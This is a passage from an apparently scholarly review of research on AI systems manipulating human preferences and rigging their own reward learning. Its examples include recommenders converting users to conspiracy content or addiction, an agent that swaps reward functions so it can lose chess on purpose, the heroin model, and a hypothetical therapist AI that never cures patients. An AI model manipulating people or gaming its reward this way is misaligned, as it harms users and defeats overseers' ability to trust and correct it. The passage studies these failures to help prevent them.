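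Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects in their definition of influence incentives. An agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible would show Bob conspiracy content about half the time, and this would convert him even though the agent gained nothing from it. Other researchers have assumed that accidental influence is usually less harmful than influence that serves the agent's objective, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can rely on this in practice. The drawback of the broader definition is that "incentive" loses some of its ordinary meaning, since an agent can have an influence incentive without benefiting from the influence.

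### Why a long horizon favours influence

The paper proves a theorem about the general pattern behind Bob's case. Suppose a person has only two possible reward functions, the world has finitely many states and changes predictably, and one action moves the person permanently from the first reward function to the second. Let r₁ be the highest long-run average reward per step that the agent can get without influencing the person, as scored by the first reward function. Let r₂ be the corresponding average after influencing the person, as scored by the second. If r₂ is greater than r₁, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person.

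The proof compares a fixed cost with a gain that keeps growing. The agent needs some number of steps to bring about the change and may lose reward during them, say C in total. After that it gains r₂ − r₁ per step on average. Over h further steps the advantage is roughly

(r₂ − r₁)h − C,

which becomes positive once h is large enough. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state, but the arithmetic is the same. At the first step the agent scores −100 instead of +10 and falls 110 behind. It then gains 90 at each later step, so it is ahead after two of them.

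The theorem applies whether or not the person wanted the change. It requires only that the changed person gives higher scores, which might happen just because they score everything more generously. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self gives 5 when the agent does nothing and 0 when it influences them, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent therefore influences the person, even though both the original and the changed self prefer that it do nothing.

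### When a short horizon is worse

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether designers should keep horizons short. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the horizon matters in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some changes, such as addiction, take many steps. It also gives influence more time to produce gains, as with Bob. But a longer horizon can also reveal downsides that a shorter one would miss, and in those cases the shorter horizon is more dangerous.

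The paper gives the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the service less later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives clickbait a score of 3 and ordinary news a score of 2, while a disillusioned reader gives clickbait 0 and news 1. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions the reader. With a horizon of one step, the agent chooses clickbait. With a horizon of three steps, starting with clickbait scores at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while two pieces of news followed by clickbait score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The agent therefore avoids clickbait until the last step, when losing the reader's trust can no longer lower its score. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

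The three effects can occur together. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but unprofitable with two to five steps, optimal with six to fifteen, and unprofitable again with sixteen or more. A system may be capable of several kinds of influence, each with its own thresholds, so a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could end up with a recommender that makes its users addicted.

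Designers may not know how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the user's whole session would last, which depended on the videos it would recommend afterwards. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, each round improves the policy, and with accurate enough predictions the process ends at the best long-horizon policy. Real recommenders don't fit this description exactly, and their users and content keep changing, so it's unclear how close they come to that policy.

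### Counting only the preferences people start with

Another remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the beginning. In the example of A's and B's wants, a list fixed at the start removed the gain from replacing people. Fixing the preferences also seems to remove the gain from changing people, because the agent can no longer raise its score by making them easier to please. But Carroll and colleagues show that this remedy creates other problems.

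Suppose Bob is already in his influenced state when the agent first learns his preferences. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step. But influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at +100, so the agent shows him the content at every step, which keeps him from recovering. If he recovered by chance, the agent would convert him back. This is called preference lock-in, because the agent holds Bob to a preference he would otherwise have given up. Asking him again periodically may not help, because influenced Bob would still say he likes the content.

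Lock-in can look like ordinary helpfulness. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorses at the first session may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client was about to question. The paper also describes a game in which a person and a robot cook together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they have just done. Someone who at first cares only about carrying plates might pick up an onion while crossing the kitchen and come to like handling onions. A robot scored by the person's starting preferences has a reason to block their access to the onions, even when using them would earn the team more points.

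The same rule can also give the agent a reason to change people. The paper adapts an example from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to do so. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike the life and scores it at −10 per step. An agent that counts only his starting preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because his later preferences don't affect its score. Those new preferences are a by-product of achieving what he wanted at the start. The example could make his later aversion as strong as we like, so there is no limit to how badly this objective can do by a person's own later scores.

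A less dramatic example works the same way. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The agent can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result scores 0, the best possible, by his starting preferences, but −5 by the preferences he has once he is anxious.

A designer might instead have the agent replan at each step, judging everything that follows by the person's current preferences. The agent would then stop pushing Derek once he disliked being a poet. But if his ambition returned after he gave up writing, the agent would start pushing him again. Influenced Bob would be no better off, because his current preferences keep him influenced.

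### Eight rules for whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. They differ in which version of the person scores each step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they then are | Changes that raise later scores by more than they cost | Converts Bob if the horizon is at least three steps |
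| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Changes that produce someone who approves of what happened | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Whatever the starting person would score highly, including staying the same | Locks in influenced Bob and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step under inaction | Whatever those versions of the person would score highly | Makes Derek a poet and shows clickbait |
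| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only under policies that leave their preferences to evolve as they would under inaction | None | Often allows nothing but inaction, and cannot help people improve |
| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Influence that pays at once | Shows clickbait, makes Derek a poet, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version would score highly | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
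| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that the agent could bring about | Only influence that each version finds at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate because it ignores every earlier objection. Its appeal is that people often judge better in hindsight. Converting Bob scores +100 with a horizon of one step, because the score depends on his preferences after the conversion. In Derek's case, the optimal policy keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so his ambition returns in time for him to look back on the poetry with approval.

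Natural-shifts reward allows for people changing on their own, so it avoids some lock-in. But inaction would leave Derek's ambition intact, so the reward uses only the ambitious Derek's preferences to score outcomes, and the agent makes him a poet. Constrained real-time reward forbids such changes outright. Designers have also developed myopic training and penalties for departing from natural shifts. The best-known privileged standard is Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

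The paper loosely matches existing training methods to these objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers like the ones people prefer when comparing its outputs. This resembles final reward if each word counts as a step. The person judges after reading the whole answer, so flattery or false confidence along the way can win approval. If each complete answer counts as one step, the method resembles myopic reward. The matches also assume that the system can tell each person's cognitive state and that people's states change in similar ways. Otherwise, the learned reward mixes the judgments of different people in different moods, and it would be surprising if that mixture had the right balance.

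### Allowing only influence that nobody would regret

The last objective in the table is the authors' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person expects it to do at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

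This rule allows some influence. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them and the present Taylor think that staying undecided is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career, but choosing between them would require another principle.

The proposal extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested for nudges, which are small interventions meant to steer people towards better choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person might also judge this, so he suggested requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge.

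In Bob's case the rule permits only inaction. Each time the agent shows him conspiracy content instead of doing nothing, the total falls by 110 according to natural Bob, and his objection is enough to rule the policy out. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 but can't rule it out, because the rule compares every policy with inaction, so inaction always passes. The rule therefore favours whichever version of a person prefers that the system do nothing.

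The rule also gives a say to versions of a person who may never exist. Suppose a tutoring system could teach a student mathematics, but under a different policy could make the student hate learning. Because the system could produce this second version of the student, that version could veto the lessons, even though nobody intends to create it. The more states of mind a system can produce, the more versions of the person have to agree, so the rule could be most restrictive for the systems with the greatest power to help.

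Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative, and suggest that where it allows nothing, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran expect that following the rule would often mean doing nothing in real situations. They think influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and conclude that a rule that mostly forbids it has little practical use.

### How much depends on Bob's numbers

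Bob's scores are invented, and the conclusion depends more on the scores he gives after his conversion than on how strongly he objects at first. If natural Bob scored conspiracy content at −1,000 instead of −100, influence would still produce a higher total than inaction, but it would take thirteen steps instead of three. If influenced Bob gave the content only +5, influence would never produce the higher total, because inaction earns +10 at every step. The argument therefore holds only if people are easier to please after the change, which is plausible for some kinds of influence and false for others.

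Natural Bob could also protect himself by objecting more strongly as the horizon gets longer. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob would have to respond, and this could continue indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

One could instead argue that the agent should convert Bob, if he really gains 100 from each piece of content once influenced. This argument assumes that a life's value is the sum of its moments and that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The second is especially doubtful here because the scores are learned by asking people to rate things, and people who change their minds may also change how they use the scale.

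### The same numbers with a different story

Changing only the story can reverse most people's judgment. In the appendix example that supplies Bob's missing scores, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

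The two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana. If they are right, no formula that uses only these states, actions and scores can produce the right behavior in both cases. Each of the eight objectives either treats Bob and Diana alike or depends on someone picking out the correct version of each person by hand. This argument reaches further than the paper's others because it also applies to objectives that nobody has proposed yet.

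One could resist this argument by denying that the cases differ. Tired Diana may simply want some peace, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. One could also object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the system deceived the person. They agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. The argument therefore shows that Bob's scores are not enough to find the right answer in his case, but not that there is no right answer.

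A related objection is that people have one true set of preferences and that apparent changes reflect moods, mistakes and biases. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued similarly in 1977 that behaviour should be explained with stable tastes. Even if this were true, a designer would need either a way to recover the true preferences from biased answers or a person in an ideal state of mind to ask. Carroll and colleagues expect neither to be available. Adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the world and using a single reward function doesn't help either, because the designer would still have to decide what reward that function gives for converting him.

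### What counts as doing nothing

Several of the definitions require a policy of doing nothing, but many systems have no obvious one. A recommender, for example, always has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. The paper describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

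The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. In the example with invented scores, suppose the service already shows only clickbait and treats this as its baseline. The trusting reader scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2, so by that reader's standard any switch to news is worse than the baseline, and the proposed rule would permit only clickbait. A company that could define its own baseline could therefore protect an existing harmful practice.

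Carroll and colleagues reply that if nobody can say what inaction would mean, designers have even more reason to be cautious about influence. That is sensible, but the rule can't be applied until someone chooses a baseline. Even a clear baseline may not be a good one, since inaction leaves Diana on the couch and Taylor stuck.

### Acceptable trade-offs without a single optimum

Parfit argued that people cannot in practice assess their lives as a whole from no particular point in time, because they always evaluate from some moment, with the concerns they have then. Pettigrew is more optimistic about decisions that change the person who makes them. He proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of the person's different selves.

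A simple version of this idea takes a weighted average of how natural and influenced Bob would judge each option. If the two have equal weight, showing conspiracy content averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the agent shows the content. It leaves Bob alone only if natural Bob has more than about 65 per cent of the weight. A weighted average states a compromise clearly, but the choice depends largely on the weights. Carroll and colleagues also warn that plans may become inconsistent if people revise the weights at every decision.

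They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People help friends, students and patients whose preferences change, usually in ways others find acceptable, although nobody has a complete theory of how to do it. Societies likewise make collective decisions even though theorems show that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property. An AI assistant might make similarly acceptable trade-offs without maximising anything that everyone agrees on.

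The comparison with collective decisions is weaker when the system can change the preferences it combines. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that a group whose members want similar things may be easier to please, so an AI system could gain by manipulating people into wanting the same things. For example, a system that chooses one film for ten people can please all of them if it first makes their tastes alike. The comparison with human helpers is also limited, because a friend does not usually search through thousands of ways to change someone's mind for the one that scores best.

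People may also have preferences about how their preferences change. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone else may be happy to acquire new tastes but not through advertising. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for research on such attitudes and on the difference between permissible change and manipulation. The model by Carroll and colleagues can express these attitudes only indirectly, because its reward functions score the agent's actions and not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to score those changes too.

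Kanwal and Tran propose using such attitudes to limit what the agent may do. The agent would try to increase the person's estimated well-being, but only through policies that meet certain conditions. One is that the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values should not conflict too much. Another is that, at the end, the person's wish that things had gone differently should not exceed a set tolerance.

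A fully converted Bob could meet both conditions, since he might feel no inner conflict and would approve of everything he saw. Asking the person at the end has the same weakness here as final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far the agent may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come from that limit. Someone would still have to decide how much change to allow, and a limit strict enough to protect Bob could also stop the trainer from helping Diana.

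## Influencing how the agent learns what people want

Carroll and colleagues mostly assume that a system can determine how each version of a person would score its actions. A system that has to infer these scores from evidence may also benefit from influencing that evidence, even if the person's preferences never change.

An agent can influence what it learns about people's wants if it learns its reward function while also acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such agents. If designers finish the learning before the agent starts to act, the agent can't bias it, but people can no longer correct the reward function when the agent finds a way to exploit it. Keeping people involved lets them make corrections, but it also lets the agent optimise their feedback. For example, if an algorithm asks a user for a password and indirectly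 earns reward when the user types the correct one, it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### A child asks a parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child chooses between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

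Let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed. A learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each history. The expected score of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The agent can raise this score by doing well according to a given reward function, or by steering towards histories that make a reward function that gives high rewards more probable.

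A learning process is uninfluenceable if the world settles which reward function is correct, and the history is only evidence about which world the agent is in. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible world μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

A weaker condition concerns only the average result. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R, which is the mixture of reward functions that the agent ends up with after history h. The process is unriggable if

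Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can expect in advance that honest evidence will move their beliefs in a particular direction.

The child's way of learning can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the parents will say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
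|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Any of the four combinations, all equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the child can learn their answer from either of them but can't change it by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother scores 10 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing, because her answer was already certain.

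When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't push the average result either way, but the answer still isn't a fact about the world. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. Each career would then have to be correct with certainty in the same world, and no fixed probabilities allow that.

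### Reversing a lesson without biasing it

An agent can manipulate a process that it cannot bias on average. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess match, and the agent is supposed to get a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it then plays white, it gets the reward when black wins.

The process is unriggable because "white should win" and "black should win" each remain the agent's goal with probability 1/2 whether or not it makes the swap. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, the swap might raise its chance of reward from about 1/2 to nearly 1. Unriggability only restricts how often the agent ends up with each goal, so the agent can still arrange to get each goal in the situations where that goal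 is easy to achieve.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the counterpart may involve reward functions that nobody proposed. In their counterpart for the child example, if both parents say "banker", the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. By the same theorem, an agent that deliberately loses its chess matches behaves as if it were learning some peculiar goal through a process it can't influence.

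### Giving up reward under every candidate function

A riggable process can lead to a stranger result. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | Banker function | Doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother under both functions. But if the child asks the mother, the banker function applies and gives 9, while if the child asks the father, the doctor function applies and gives 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though this is the worse choice whichever career is right.

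An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Its choice of policy can't change the average mixture of reward functions, so a policy that is certain to be worse under all of them also has a lower expected score. Armstrong and colleagues prove a converse, that every riggable process would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty if its candidate reward functions were replaced with suitable others and the rest of its structure stayed the same. A particular riggable agent may never make such a sacrifice, but only because its candidate functions happen not to reward one.

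### What the agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the example in a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and every step costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each function half weight.

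The experiment compares this standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked. The true scores in the table also use the mother's answer. The agents learned by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
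|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same thing, either answer equally likely | Asks either parent's answer from the father and follows it | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

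In the first row, the agent already knows that its mother will say "banker", but the banker function gets full weight only once she has said it. So the agent walks to her and back to ask a pointless question, even though going straight to the money would be better under both functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking. If it doesn't ask, it can count half the value of the money, which gives 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asks, it is left with the doctor function and gets at most 1. The agent behaves as though not knowing the answer made the money valuable, even though it could predict the answer perfectly.

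When the parents' answers are unrelated, the agent asks the father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and in those cases the agent's true score is −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45.

These results show that optimal behaviour can go wrong in the ways the theory predicts. The grid was built to produce such cases, so it does not show how common they are in practical systems.

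### Learning from what people would have said

A general remedy is to base the agent's objective on something it can't influence. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the function itself. If the envelope was sealed an hour ago, the agent can't affect its contents. The designers could also build a counterfactual agent, which maximises the function that someone would have written in an hour's time had they never switched the agent on. This agent can still forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

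Formally, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the correct reward function in each world by what the original process would have learned under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. This works for any learning process, including a riggable one.

The designers have to choose the default policy well, because it determines whose answer counts. In the grid, asking the father earns a low true score only because the default is to visit the mother. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third row would have been correct. The agent also needs a good enough model of the world to estimate what would have happened under a policy it isn't following.

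A more serious cost is that people lose some of their ability to correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires designers to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A person who learns something important by watching the agent work can't add it to an envelope whose contents depend on the agent never having been switched on. (Other designs also try to remove the agent's influence from its objective, with costs of their own.)

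Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, expect designers to proceed by trial and error, adding assumptions about human values as they see what the system does. During that period the system isn't aligned with what people want, and if it is powerful enough, it may have a reason to prevent further changes.

### Preferences as fixed facts

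Even if an agent can't influence what it learns, it may draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Armstrong's forum post *Heroin model* describes an AI that treats a person's preferences as a historical fact and still acts as if it were manipulating them.

The AI can either force heroin on someone or leave them alone. If it forces heroin on them, they will desperately seek more. Otherwise they will make a moderate effort to avoid it. The AI considers simple preferences, such as disliking heroin, and compound ones, such as strongly wanting heroin after being forced to take it and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise. It assumes that people act rationally on their preferences.

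At first the AI gives a probability of 0.45 to a strong dislike of heroin and 0.45 to a mild dislike. A strong dislike scores forcing at −2 and leaving the person alone at +2, while a mild dislike scores them at −1 and +1. Even if the remaining probability of 0.1 all went to a strong liking for heroin, the expected scores would be

forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

leaving alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15.

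The AI therefore leaves the person alone. Now suppose it learns exactly how people behave in both situations before it decides. Because it assumes people are rational, only the compound preference fits their behavior. Under that preference, forcing heroin on the person scores 2, because they will strongly want what they are getting, and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on them.

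The AI correctly predicts what the person will do, but it wrongly treats the craving as evidence of what the person wanted all along, when the drug would produce the craving in anyone. More observation can't correct this, because a complicated enough set of preferences can make any behaviour look rational. In this model, better predictions make the AI behave worse. The learning process would also pass the test for being uninfluenceable, since the AI regards the compound preference as a fact it cannot change.

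Some readers questioned whether the person is irrational. Avoiding heroin unless one is already addicted seems sensible, and someone could rationally want more of a drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms. Another reader replaced the heroin with a sock. If someone who receives one sock then looks for another, giving them the first may have been acceptable, although the formal structure is the same. Like the cases of Bob and Diana, this suggests that the formal description leaves out what makes some influences acceptable and others not. Armstrong replied that "heroin replaces the person's preferences" and "the person has compound preferences about heroin" predict the same behaviour, so an AI needs prior assumptions about what counts as irrational.

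### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor objected in the comments on Armstrong's *Heroin model* that the person never chooses whether the AI gives them heroin. Their behaviour therefore shows what they want in each situation, but not which situation they prefer to be in. If the AI subtracts 1,000 from every score in the heroin branch, the new preferences predict exactly the same behaviour, but the AI now leaves the person alone. With the post's own numbers, subtracting 2 is enough, because forcing heroin on the person then scores 0 and leaving them alone scores 1. So the AI's decision depends on its prior assumptions, and the evidence doesn't push it towards heroin.

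Taylor added that behaviour could show which branch the person preferred if they had some control over which one occurred. Suppose giving heroin always coincided with another event that the person could help cause or prevent. A rational person who preferred the heroin branch would try to cause the event, and one who preferred the other branch would try to prevent it. If they did neither, the AI should conclude that the branches are about equally good, so it would have no reason to favour either.

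Armstrong answered that comparing different utility functions always requires a common scale, and that a method for setting that scale might also put the two branches on the same scale. He had first designed the model around reward signals. The AI would treat the strength of someone's efforts as a measure of how much reward they get, so desperately seeking heroin would indicate that the heroin branch is worth more. Taylor asked why it shouldn't instead indicate that going without heroin has become very unpleasant, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

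Taylor and Armstrong also disagreed about what to call the problem. An addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, so addiction can make preferences harder to satisfy. Taylor thought the model showed at most an AI that makes people seek rewards, rather than one that makes them want things that are already true. Armstrong thought replacing someone's wishes about art and meaning with a single craving did make that person easier to satisfy. He added that the AI could offer a short-term dose of heroin to anyone who named a particular reward function as their true one, then treat the answer as sincere.

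Given Taylor's objection, the model shows only that an AI may reach a terrible conclusion from perfectly accurate observations, not that it would tend to. The danger depends on how the AI compares situations that the person never gets to choose between, and the designers have to supply that comparison.

### Telling wants from mistakes

The heroin case is an instance of a general limit on learning from behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Gorman and Armstrong state the limit in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If R is a person's reward function, p is the way they turn it into choices, and π is the resulting behaviour, then

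H(R, p) > H(π).

A person's behaviour contains less information than the combination of wants and reasoning that produced it, so a learner can't recover both from behaviour alone. It also needs what Gorman and Armstrong call normative assumptions. People make many of these without noticing, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Writing out a full list by hand would be far too complicated.

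They also simulated a recommender to see what happens when a system learns about both wants and weaknesses. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and gets a reward if the user watches to the end. A video matches the user's preferences to some degree, and its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match the user's weaknesses to some degree. If Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances from a perfect match, the probability that the user finishes the video is

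e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

while the benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², so only the match with preferences counts. A negative benefit means that the user would have been better off doing something else.

A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, but the average benefit to them was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video users would like best, they finished only about 46 per cent, but the average benefit was about +3. For all the recommenders that started with less knowledge and maximised completed views, the average benefit moved towards −2.4 as they learned. The one that initially knew only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it discovered their weaknesses.

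The sizes of these effects depend on the formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose. The direction is harder to dismiss, because a system whose reward depends on people's choices will use whatever affects those choices. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly, without first learning their biases and working backwards. This is hard to do when behaviour is the main evidence, because by their own argument a learner can't infer values from behaviour without some view of how people go wrong.

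### People who are still finding out what they like

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that a person's mistakes follow a fixed pattern. But someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences under two models of how people learn.

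One model assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then identify the best action by guessing that it is the person's most recent choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the person's preferences. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally.

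The other model assumes that people choose better options more often but never exclusively. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βR), where R is the person's current estimate of its reward, β measures how consistently they choose the better option, and the estimates become accurate over time. The less favoured choices now carry information, because the difference in reward between two actions is

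(1/β) ln(frequency of one / frequency of the other).

If β is 1 and someone chooses thrillers 60 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent, thrillers are worth about 0.69 more to them than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and continues to choose every option some of the time.

This is progress on inference, but it doesn't solve the heroin problem. The method recovers rewards only up to a constant, which the proof fixes by assumption, and Taylor's objection concerns that kind of constant. The model also assumes that the person has one true reward function that they gradually discover, so it doesn't cover people whose tastes change. The observer only watches, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what it could gain by acting through the person. An incentive to bias the learning could also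 arise in that setting.

### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose things for what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small confusion between means and ends can produce the worst possible result.

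The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state worth −1, then a goal worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 per cent chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average.

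| | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round the cycle | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, because people value getting there. The goal is worth 20 times as much, but the agent can collect the intermediate reward at every step, so it stays in the intermediate state forever.

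A common training method creates this error. People choose between short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge each clip by the total reward within it. If they also consider what would happen after each clip, the learned reward for its final state includes the rewards they expect later. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward of a state equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder that led towards a key and then stayed on the top rung.

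The paper applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the system learns from which session transcripts therapists prefer, it may learn to assign reward to each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the system would do best by repeating the one-minute exercise and never curing anyone, even though every therapist who supplied the data wanted a cure.

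In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a better model of choice that includes people's expectations about the future. But Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the problem. The result requires a valuable goal that the agent can rarely revisit and a stepping stone where it can stay. They have not proved it for more complex environments, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real environments.

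### Several people with several agents

An agent may also gain by influencing what another agent learns. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with a game in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. There are two types of vaccine, and each person's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

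where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers made of each type and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person favours type one. The people say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

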